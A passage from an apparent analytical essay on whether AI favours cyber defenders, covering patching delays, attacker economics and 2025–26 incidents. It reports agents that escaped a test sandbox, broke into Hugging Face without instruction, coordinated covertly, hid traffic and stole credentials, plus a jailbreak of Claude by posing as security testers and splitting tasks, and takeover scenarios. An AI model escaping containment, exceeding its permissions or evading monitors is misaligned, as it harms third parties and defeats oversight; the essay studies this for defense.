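| Share of flaws that organizations fully patched | 38% | 26% |
| Flaws the median organization had to patch | 11 | 16 |
| Share of cases still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw | 27% | 35% |

Abbasi also reports a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it. This is shorter than the 43 days because he counts each affected machine separately. If a company patches 90 of its 100 machines on day 9 and the other ten on day 43, the median machine takes nine days, but the company takes 43 days to patch the flaw fully, and until then an attacker can exploit it on any of the last ten machines.

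The nine-day median didn't change in 2025, and Abbasi concludes that defenders worked as hard as before but had far more to do. The number of cases in Qualys's records rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Organizations patched 63.7 million of those 527.3 million before CISA listed the flaw, 30 percent more than in 2024, but the share patched that early fell from 16.6 to 12.1 percent.

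Some of this growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines or gaining customers. The number of cases rose by 78 percent in the last year, while the median organization's list of flaws grew by only about 45 percent. Abbasi argues that no incremental spending on staff, tools or processes can close the gap, and that organizations need automated repair. Qualys sells a product built around that idea. His data show that the work grew faster than the capacity to do it, but not what would happen if organizations added much more capacity.

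Attackers' speed is harder to establish. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) claims that AI is shrinking the time attackers take to exploit a known flaw "from months to mere hours". It gives no distribution, so hours could be the typical time or only the fastest. Attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 31 percent of breaches, which put flaws ahead of stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years. Verizon's researchers attribute this more to slow patching than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

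The WannaCry ransomware spread to hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. The same year, intruders entered the credit agency Equifax through a flaw that had been public for just over two months. A company that always took 43 days to patch fully would have escaped both attacks, but it would have been exposed for more than five weeks to attackers as fast as those who exploited the BeyondTrust flaw within four days.

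These patching times also affect whether defenders fix more than half of their finds in time, as they must in the search model. If attackers need a week to write an exploit, even strong security programs fix only 30 to 40 percent of cases in time. If attackers need four weeks, defenders fix 65 percent. Defenders can therefore fall below half because attackers get faster, even if patching doesn't slow down.

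The comparison is rough because CISA lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it, so attacks begin before the listing. An unpatched machine also may not be breached, since an attacker still has to find it and get past any other protection.

### What a head start is worth

AI companies have tried to give defenders more time by initially restricting access to their best models. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that is right, a defender with early access has at least four months before criminals can download something comparable.

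A four-month lead for defenders looks long enough for a typical organization to patch its systems. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw 30 days after defenders get access to it, the developers release a patch 14 days later, and the organization takes the median 43 days to install it everywhere. It would finish on day 87, about five weeks before the lead ends. A hospital that takes health care's average of 491 days would finish on day 535, more than ten months after even a seven-month lead ended.

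The lead mostly helps with flaws that are still secret, because attackers can turn a patch into an exploit with a much weaker model than the one needed to find the flaw. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) report that one of them used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working from the flaws' public CVE descriptions and the record of changes to the code. They also cite a researcher who gave GPT-4 the patches for a flaw in a widely used networking library and asked it to write an attack. Both models are much older than the open-weight models of 2026.

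In the example, attackers can therefore start on day 44, when the patch comes out, rather than after four months. Early access gives developers time to find and fix flaws before criminals find them, but it does little to protect users during the weeks they spend installing the fixes. Where maintainers haven't patched the flaws that AI companies reported to them, users have no fix to install.

The lead also goes only to those with access. A few large banks with Mythos were passing information to smaller banks without it, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Slash Patch Times as Anthropic’s Mythos Exposes Security Gaps*. This helps with software they have in common, but not with a program that only the small bank uses. Governments can shorten the lead too. In 2026 the United States banned exports of Mythos for three weeks, which took away between a tenth and a sixth of the head start for any foreign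 defender relying on it. A state with a capable model of its own, or a stolen one, may not be behind.

### Organizations that weren't worth attacking

Murphy and Stone argue that many trailing-edge organizations have been safe because attacking them didn't pay. There have always been more vulnerable organizations than attackers could get around to, and they give three reasons for this:

- Skilled people had to do much of the work, from choosing a target to moving through its network.
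- Such people were scarce, partly because honest software jobs pay well.
- Investigators often identified attackers by their habits, such as reusing the same malicious code, and some of those attackers went to prison.

AI weakens all three. It can carry out more of an attack without supervision and coach people who lack the skills. It can also write new code for each attack, so investigators have fewer of the attacker's habits to recognize.

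A small clinic can serve as an example. An attacker's average profit is

*p* × *V* − *C* − *L*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what a success pays, *C* is the cost of labor and computing, and *L* is the expected penalty, meaning the chance of getting caught multiplied by how much the attacker would pay to avoid the punishment. Suppose the clinic would pay a $20,000 ransom and an attack has a 10 percent chance of success, so an attack brings in $2,000 on average. All these figures are invented.

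| Situation | Cost of the attack | Expected penalty | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person does the work | $5,000 | $2,000 | −$5,000 |
| AI does most of the work | $500 | $2,000 | −$500 |
| AI also hides who did it | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |

The clinic's defenses are the same in every row. In the second row, fear of the police still deters attackers even though the attack costs a tenth as much, so catching criminals may matter more as attacks become cheaper to carry out.

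Even some organizations that would have been profitable to attack used to escape because attackers had limited time. If an attack took a skilled person two weeks, he could attack about 25 organizations a year and would choose the most profitable 25. With AI doing the work, he can attack every organization that yields a profit.

In the last row, the clinic would have to cut the attacker's chance of success from 10 percent to 5 percent to make an attack unprofitable again. Better backups might have the same effect by making the clinic less willing to pay. Neither requires the clinic to have AI as good as the attacker's. But if the attacker's cost and expected penalty together fell to $100, the clinic would have to cut the chance of success to 0.5 percent.

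Murphy and Stone expect attacks to get better as well as cheaper. AI can scan the internet for organizations that still run a vulnerable version of a program, and a patch can lead attackers to similar flaws in the same software. In 2025 Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software, and within days Chinese state hackers were exploiting a similar one that it hadn't patched. Matching today's best patching times may therefore not be enough for an organization that is only now trying to catch up.

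They conclude that the offense-defense balance hardly matters for these organizations. Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve describes what happens when both sides invest more, but an organization that doesn't respond to attackers' investment falls behind wherever it is on the curve.

One objection is that criminals avoid attacks that would provoke a government response, so cheaper attacks won't necessarily lead to more attacks. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint is harder to coordinate among many attackers, and that attackers misjudge the damage they will do. The group behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said it hadn't meant to cause shortages.

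The payoff for attackers may be a weaker point in their case. A criminal who breaks into a thousand clinics still has to collect a thousand ransoms and launder the money, and stolen records lose value as more reach the market. WannaCry did more than $4 billion in damage but brought in only about $250,000. But WannaCry's purpose is still unclear, and low profits won't deter attackers who don't want money.

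In DSIT's survey of British businesses, 17 percent of the smallest had been victims of a cybercrime in the past year, compared with 48 percent of large ones. If cheaper attacks are removing small organizations' protection, that gap should narrow. Low losses also help explain why so many owners spend little on security. Among businesses that had a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was zero, and only about one in twenty put the cost at £4,000 or more.

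### Why patching takes so long

Equifax had money, security staff and a warning from the US government, and it started patching at once. It missed one web application on an old part of its network because its process depended on employees remembering what software they ran. Intruders got in through that application, took records on about 148 million Americans, and went unnoticed for eleven weeks.

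An audit years earlier had recommended that Equifax adopt automatic patching tools and build an accurate inventory of its systems, but the company hadn't finished either. Two executives shared responsibility for the work, and their teams communicated badly. Murphy and Stone think AI could now build such an inventory by reading network traffic and system logs, which would probably have revealed the forgotten server. Equifax would still have had to buy the tool, connect it to every part of the network and act on what it found.

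Some machines run software that its maker no longer supports, so it won't be patched. A source in The Star's *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) said Mythos put banks under pressure to replace such technology. Replacing a payment system is a much bigger job than patching it, and AI models are still worse at reworking old code than at writing new code.

Testing each update takes time, and installing it can interrupt service. The Star's sources expected that faster patching would force banks to take systems offline more often. Automated testing can shorten the wait, but only for organizations with a copy of their systems to test on.

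**Procurement.** A buyer has the most influence over a software vendor before signing the contract. After that, it usually has to accept the vendor's patching schedule, so Murphy and Stone want buyers to check a vendor's security record first. Defensive AI needs checking too, because a tool with access to a whole network is an attractive target. These checks slow adoption, but skipping them could be worse. The World Economic Forum reports that the share of organizations that assess the security of their AI tools rose from 37 to 64 percent in a year.

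In the same survey, 54 percent of organizations named a lack of knowledge or skills as an obstacle to using AI for security, making it the most common one, and 41 percent named the need for human oversight. Both obstacles have more to do with staffing than with the AI models. Murphy and Stone warn that if many organizations wait until they have been attacked, they will all try to hire from the same small pool at once. Even those that find people may need years to modernize their systems.

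**Losses that fall on others.** Suppose an attack would cost a clinic $200,000 and its patients another $300,000 through stolen identities and missed treatment. If the chance of an attack is 2 percent a year, the clinic's expected loss is $4,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to spend $5,000 a year on prevention. Including the patients' losses raises the expected loss to $10,000 a year, which makes the spending worthwhile.

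Murphy and Stone propose letting people sue organizations that lose their data through unreasonably poor security. They accept that this may not lead small organizations to improve their security, because they may never hear of the rule or may have too little money for a lawsuit to matter. For these organizations, they suggest that governments pay for or carry out security audits. A clinic would then learn about its forgotten server before an intruder did, though it would still need someone to fix it.

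### What the work cost one bank

Bank of America has had few of these problems with money or motivation, so its response to Mythos shows what fast repair takes. It hired 1,000 contractors in the second quarter of 2026 to join 3,000 people already working on patching, according to ITPro's *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*. The contractors were still there in October. JPMorganChase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said hundreds of people there were working full time on similar problems.

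The dollar cost is less certain. International Business Times' *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws* shows that the "couple hundred million plus" chief executive Brian Moynihan mentioned for the third quarter covered compliance with money-laundering rules as well as the flaws that AI found. TechRadar's *Bank of America had to hire 1,000 contractors to patch software flaws* nevertheless attributes spending of hundreds of millions to the flaws. If a contractor costs $200,000 a year, which is only a guess, 1,000 of them cost $50 million a quarter.

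Neither figure shows how much safer the bank became. Moynihan didn't say how serious the flaws were, according to Cybernews' *Bank of America hires 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Mythos*. The Star's source said Mythos was finding hundreds to thousands of low- or moderate-severity flaws at banks. Some may matter more than their ratings suggest, because attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

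The spending sped up patching across the industry. According to the same source, banks in some cases took only days to patch flaws that they might once have left for weeks. This is evidence against Abbasi's claim that extra staff can't close the gap, at least for institutions that can hire thousands of people. It is less encouraging for other institutions, such as hospitals, because contractors who are patching banks' systems aren't available to them.

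Moynihan expects the cost to fall. "Once you patch, you don't have to patch as much," he said. That is right only if new code and better models don't keep adding to the list of flaws. If the contractors are still there after several more model releases, the extra work will look more like a permanent cost than a backlog.

### Defense supplied by vendors

Perhaps small organizations don't need to adopt much defensive AI themselves. A cloud company that runs a clinic's email and records can patch them for all its customers in one night, just as mail providers update their spam filters. Murphy and Stone agree that software patched by its vendor gets fixed much faster than software maintained by customers, and that users benefit when large technology companies invest in security.

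This is the best reply to their argument, and many organizations could already benefit. In DSIT's survey, 48 percent of businesses had an outside cybersecurity provider. Among the smallest firms, the share rose from 39 to 44 percent in a year. But an outside provider may only respond when something breaks, so these figures don't show how many firms have someone patching for them.

Institutions that rely on vendors are also exposed to their vendors' security failures. Breaches that involved a third party rose by 60 percent in Verizon's latest data and now make up 48 percent of the total. The number would rise anyway as organizations buy more services, so it doesn't prove that vendors are less secure than their customers would be alone. But one flaw at a vendor can expose thousands of customers at once, and only 15 percent of British businesses review the risks from their immediate suppliers.

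How far vendors can help depends on what an institution runs. A hospital can move its email, payroll and perhaps its patient records to the cloud. But its scanners and infusion pumps stay in the building, and the hospital can't safely install new software on them without the manufacturer. An intruder can get in through an old scanner even if the hospital's email is well patched. WannaCry disrupted Britain's National Health Service two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited.

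Local governments can buy many ordinary services from the cloud too, but a town may have a tax or housing system that a local contractor wrote for it years ago. No large vendor has the code, and the only remaining expert on the system may be about to retire. Politics can also push public bodies away from the biggest suppliers. The World Economic Forum reports that Copenhagen and some German federal agencies have begun moving to regional cloud services to depend less on foreign companies. They gain more control over their data, but a smaller supplier may have fewer people to patch its systems.

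Centrally run defenses reach industrial equipment least. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that let attackers read secrets from a server's memory. Operators of ordinary web servers could install the simple fix quickly, but factories had to wait weeks for the makers of their control systems to add it to their products, test it and send it out. Factories whose control systems came from makers that had gone out of business never received it.

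Owners of such equipment can still separate it from the internet and monitor the network around it for intruders. AI can help with the monitoring. Among the World Economic Forum's energy-sector respondents who use AI for security, 69 percent use it to detect intrusions and anomalies. But a system trained on one factory's normal traffic may be of little use in another with different machines. Each site has to set up its own system and pay someone to respond to the alarms.

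## Incidents of 2025 and 2026 with AI on one or both sides

An intrusion alarm helps only if someone acts on it before the attacker succeeds. For a few recent attacks carried out mostly by AI, the companies involved have published enough detail to compare the attackers' speed with the defenders'.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude to break into organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that they got into a handful of them.

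People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, exploit it and explore the network behind it. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. At its busiest, the system carried out several operations a second. The group relied mostly on freely available security tools, so AI added labor more than new techniques.

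Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The hackers got around this by claiming to be security professionals testing defenses, and by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic eventually detected them because of their sustained activity. It spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organizations. Its investigators used Claude to analyze the data.

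Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so it is unclear from its report how long the hackers worked before anyone noticed. Anthropic also doesn't say whether any target had detected them. Banning an account doesn't remove an intruder from a network they have already entered. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams, who may have been able to continue without Claude.

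Claude's mistakes limited the harm too. It overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic could see the campaign because the hackers used a model on its servers. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, only the targets could have noticed the campaign. The case therefore supports the argument that closed models give defenders an advantage.

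### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

By July 2026, AI agents could carry out a long attack without a person approving each step. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of the safeguards in its public products to measure their full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages. Without being told to, they then broke into Hugging Face, having inferred that it might hold material about the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release.

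Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behavior for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. They had so many long transcripts that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They didn't examine how OpenAI investigated the incident, so the dates of its response come mainly from OpenAI's own account.

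The table draws on the technical report OpenAI published in August and on Hugging Face's disclosures. A cluster is a group of servers that administrators manage together.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reach the internet, and around this time an OpenAI team sees some of the activity |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; OpenAI's staff trace it to the test and let the test continue |
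| July 5 | After a second alert, OpenAI finds that agents control an internal server and takes it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| July 11 | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 12 | Agents have administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's clusters |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
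| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects them to the attack on Hugging Face |

The agents went from a first foothold on one server to control of several clusters in less than 13 hours. They spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to the company's timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. They therefore had extensive control for most of that time.

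Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's count of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, which includes the agents' preparations elsewhere. The agents averaged more than five actions a minute on July 11, the busiest day. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed. Failures set the agents back little, because they could try something else immediately.

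The Hugging Face intrusion relied partly on ordinary weaknesses. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a configuration error had given one shared account full control of several clusters. Correcting that required somebody to check which accounts had such access, but it didn't require a better AI model than the attacker's.

### How Hugging Face used AI

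Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Several alerts together exposed the intrusion.

According to noze's summary of the later timeline, several security tools had produced warnings, but Hugging Face's systems didn't connect them or raise the alert level while the attack was under way. This is compatible with the earlier account if the system made the connection late. July 11 was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. At the speed of this attack, a response within the first hour or two could have stopped the agents before they controlled several clusters.

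AI was clearly more useful once Hugging Face knew about the attack. The company's analysis agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the intruders had done and which passwords and keys they had accessed. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days.

The intruders had disguised much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the passwords and keys that Hugging Face later found by decoding that traffic. An investigator who stopped there could have left the intruders with working passwords.

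### Whether open models patched the flaws

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in-house.

Zuckerberg cited the incident in his essay for Meta as a case of a company relying on open models "to patch vulnerabilities". Hugging Face's disclosure supports the claim that it relied on open models, but not that it used them for patching. It describes GLM-5.2 as a tool for forensic analysis and lists the repair of the flaws separately, without naming any model. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement on the incident that Hugging Face had used open models to investigate the attack and begin containing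 it. An AI model may have helped write the patches too, but neither company says so.

The corrected claim is still relevant to the premise of access. The attacking agents ran on a research model that nobody outside OpenAI could use, with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's first choice of model refused to help. The company stopped the attack with an older detection system and an openly available model, so a defender can sometimes succeed with a worse model than the attacker's. Hugging Face also owned the network and could cut off access, an advantage no attacker has.

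Few hospitals could do the same. Hugging Face's business is AI, and it had the staff and hardware to set up a large model during an emergency. It advises other defenders to choose and test, before an incident, a model they can run themselves.

Defenders can be given a model that will do this work without publishing it for everyone. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives approved security teams wider access to its models. A hospital that joined such a program in advance might avoid the refusals without its own hardware, though it would have to send its logs to an outside company. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. The case shows that defenders need a capable model that won't refuse them, but it doesn't settle whether everyone, including criminals, should be able to download that model.

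### What limited the harm at Hugging Face

The agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that appear to relate to the test, but they also copied private code and stole credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and software. It rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

The agents' goals probably limited the damage more than the defense did. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI's scoring worked. Neither goal required destroying anything. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Forlini that the agents issued every destructive command to the company's cloud services with a setting that only simulates the result.

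They reached the company's private source code and opened a proposed change there, but the change never became part of a release. An intruder with other aims, such as planting malicious code, could have used the same access very differently, so the five affected datasets are a poor guide to what such an intruder would have done in the same two and a half days.

### Why OpenAI was slower to notice

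OpenAI had some of the best models in the world and far more compute than Hugging Face, but it took eight days from the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers to investigate the agents, and another day to connect them to the attack. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

OpenAI had not permanently stopped the tests after earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. After the June 27 alert, on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. After the July 5 alert, OpenAI closed the routes it had found, but the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know that the agents' message board existed or why it mattered.

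OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also says the safeguards on its public products would have recognized the agents' behavior as unsafe. Those safeguards weren't running during the tests, where the attack began. This matters for the parity argument because OpenAI had the models and the money but wasn't using its best defenses there.

Ordinary patching was a problem there too. On July 19, agents took control of one of OpenAI's machines through a Linux flaw that was already public, using an exploit they had downloaded and adapted.

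A case involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, took longer to come to light. The access took place in June 2026, but OpenAI didn't learn of it until August, one to three months later, and reported it in September. Those dates alone don't establish how much harm the access did.

### The flaws in PHP and Java

In October and November 2026, defenders found serious flaws with AI's help, and fixing them caused part of the trouble. In October, AI helped uncover flaws in PHP, a programming language used to run websites around the world. According to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), security officials and companies urged everyone to update, and some commentators called the month "Black October".

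The next month, the security startup Calif said it had used AI to help find a flaw in Java, another programming language. About 90 percent of the largest American companies use Java. Its owner, Oracle, released a security update, and on November 17 US authorities urged organizations to install it.

An Associated Press report that KSL published describes both discoveries but mentions no attacks using either flaw. As with the flaws Anthropic found, a lack of known attacks doesn't show that defenders patched in time.

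The same report says that work on the PHP flaws caused limited outages and delays. A programming language is harder to patch safely than a single application because many programs depend on it. An update that closes the flaw on a company's website can also break its payroll system.

### The outages of November 2026

Several large organizations lost important services within about a week. The table gives each organization's own explanation and the dates from the Associated Press report. The FAA is the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control, and the NSA is the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence.

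| Organization | Date | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | November 11 | A failure during a server upgrade, which it traced to a "latent defect" in an earlier network fix |
| FAA | November 13 | Instability in its "legacy equipment" |
| JPMorgan Chase | November 16 | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| Apple | November 17 | An internal update |
| NSA | November 17 | Trouble during "scheduled routine maintenance" |

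The FAA's explanation comes from Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, which relays a Financial Times report. Singh dates the Microsoft outage two days later than the Associated Press does, and the NSA outage one day later.

Microsoft's outage lasted about a day and disrupted email in more than 70 countries. The FAA's outage stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. Payments at JPMorgan Chase were delayed, and the NSA lost a network it uses for classified messages. Neither the companies nor the government found evidence of a cyberattack.

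None of the explanations in the table mentions a hurried security patch. Officials and outside experts made that link, and it is strongest for the NSA. Jay Clayton, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies as US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after work to patch the PHP flaws, and that this had happened at the NSA.

Others made a broader claim with less direct knowledge. Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said there was "good reason to believe" that efforts to make systems safer had caused the disruptions. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes several security specialists who agree that hurried patching contributes to outages. One of them, Anne Neuberger, a former White House official who is now a partner at a16z,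 thinks AI helps defenders more than attackers but still expects patching on this scale to cause some failures.

Clayton also told Congress there was no sign the outages were related. This is consistent with his account of the NSA's trouble, because a patch could cause one outage without causing the others. Separate organizations could also all be patching too fast without any technical connection between their failures.

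The theory of hurried patching fits the Microsoft case least well. The company began installing the network fix in the summer, before the alarm over PHP, and hasn't said what the fix was for. If it was for security, the outage was a side effect of defense, but not of a rush in October or November. Microsoft said that AI agents didn't cause the outage. Apple's update may or may not have contained security patches. At the FAA, old equipment may have failed on its own, or a recent change may have strained it.

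A cluster of outages is also weak evidence of a common cause, since large systems fail regularly and people look for a pattern once several have failed close together. But more patching would make such clusters more likely even if nobody became more careless. If a company installs 50 updates a month on important systems and one update in 1,000 causes an outage, it can expect an outage about every 20 months. With five times as many updates, it can expect one about every four months. If less testing also doubles the risk of each update, it can expect one about every two months.

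Qualys counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft addressed in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. One update can fix many flaws, so the number of updates to install has probably grown much less.

### When haste is worth the risk

A faulty patch can do as much damage as an attack, but patching quickly can still be the right choice.

Suppose a bank can install a patch tonight with a 1 percent chance of an outage that costs $10 million. If it tests the patch for a week first, the chance falls to 0.1 percent. Testing saves $90,000 in expected outage costs. If a break-in would cost $100 million, testing is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during that week is below 0.09 percent, ignoring the cost of the test.

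When attackers needed months to write an exploit, the chance of an attack on an unpatched system was often low enough for a bank to delay patching. If AI lets attackers write one in hours, the bank may do better to patch at once and accept an occasional outage from a faulty update. Offensive AI can then cause losses even at a bank that attackers never breach. A reliable way to undo faulty updates would reduce those losses.

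### Which incidents become public

Company disclosures are a selective record. An AI company can report a campaign it caught on its own servers, as Anthropic did, but not one it missed or one that ran on somebody else's model. Targeted companies can't report intrusions they never notice, and they rarely have a reason to publish a report on those they stop within minutes.

Some incidents become public without anyone saying whether AI was involved. In November an anonymous source told the Associated Press that hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system, but it wasn't clear who was responsible. The case can't yet be used as evidence for or against parity between defensive and offensive AI.

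Suppose AI agents attack 1,000 organizations. Defenders stop 950 of the attacks, 40 succeed unnoticed, and the victims discover the other ten. If five of those victims publish what happened, the public sees five successful attacks and none of the 950 failures. The public might have seen the same five reports if defenders had stopped only 500 attacks and 490 had succeeded unnoticed.

The Hugging Face case is also unusually well documented because the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, so investigators could read their messages and much of their reasoning. Investigators won't often have that access. If a criminal gang had been responsible, Hugging Face would have had only its own logs and whatever it could recover from the machines the gang used. When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, it couldn't tell which model the attackers had used.

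One reliable case is enough to show that something is possible. AI agents have gone from a single foothold to control of several clusters at a capable technology company in under 13 hours, so a security team that needs a weekend to respond is too slow for some attacks. The Hugging Face case also shows that a defender can use AI to shorten an investigation from days to hours, if the company's estimate is right. But we can't tell from these cases whether 13 hours is fast or slow for this kind of attack, or how often AI attacks succeed in general, even though Anthropic reported a handful of intrusions among 30 targets.

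More reports next year wouldn't prove that attacks using AI had become more common, because companies may have become better at noticing AI or more willing to disclose it. To estimate a rate, a regulator could choose hospitals at random and have investigators search their logs for intrusions, whether or not the hospitals had reported any. The investigators would also need to record failed attempts, and the hospitals would have to keep their logs long enough to be searched.

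## Whether the evidence extends to an adversary that seeks catastrophe

Even an accurate count of hospital intrusions would mostly cover attackers who want money or information. But Zuckerberg and others extend the parity argument to far worse threats, including engineered pandemics and AI systems that try to take power from people.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a risk as catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows an eventual recovery, and as existential if humanity could never recover its potential. Banks and email providers learned to stop attacks largely by studying the ones that got through, but nobody can learn that way from an existential catastrophe.

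The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, uses "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can't regain it, or can do so only through extreme sacrifice. For this to happen, an AI would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. Some experts find loss of control implausible, while others take human extinction seriously as a possible result. When the review came out in February, nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack. OpenAI's agents carried one out against Hugging Face five months later, though taking over a country would be much harder than breaking into a company.

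### Many agents that check one another

In his 2026 essay for Meta, Zuckerberg argues that no single superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict. He wants as many people and businesses as possible to have agents that pursue their own goals and check one another, much as competitors do in a market. Several developers whose models have different values would provide another check. He considers it most dangerous for developers to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

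He imagines that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer and wins cases they deserve to lose. If everyone had such a lawyer, he argues, courts would be fairer than they are today. But a court has a judge and gives each side time to answer the other, while an attacker who releases a pathogen doesn't wait for a reply. The example therefore assumes a balance between offense and defense that the parity argument has to prove.

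Zuckerberg also argues that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinize agents, developers will have aligned them with their users. But an agent may behave well, and so earn people's trust, only because it has had no opportunity to gain from behaving badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly recognize when someone is testing them, so good behavior in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

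*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Aguirre's response. He pointed out that AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable.

### The exchange over "AI 2027"

Buterin made a more detailed case in response to "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, an American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese rival and wrongly believes that its AI shares its goals. An AI called Consensus-1 eventually takes control of the world. In 2030 it kills most people with biological weapons that have spread unnoticed, and drones kill the survivors.

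In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objects that in the AI 2027 scenario, the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors.

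He names three conditions for such defenses to work:

- Local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control must run physical security.
- The AI must be unable to hack all of their defenses at once.
- It must be unable to persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves.

Buterin is optimistic about hacking because he expects developers to eventually find the flaws in critical software before they release it. *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* (Inabinet, 2026) describes his more recent case for using AI in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that code meets its specification. Buterin also proposes countering persuasion by giving politicians and other decision-makers a loyal AI adviser only slightly less capable than the persuader.

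Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, asks who would build the adviser. In the scenario, nobody knows how to make an AI loyal, and he imagines the leading companies buying, absorbing or crushing their rivals in 2028. Hostile AIs would then develop most new defensive technology and could secretly sabotage whatever threatened their plans.

Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thinks people might notice. OpenBrain could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defenses and see whether its AI had left out any good ones. Kokotajlo answers that the AI could make a show of funding many projects and neglect only those that would stop it, and the staff wouldn't agree that this was suspicious. His answer is persuasive for a company that trusts its AI, but he accepts that the situation would be different if the whole staff distrusted it.

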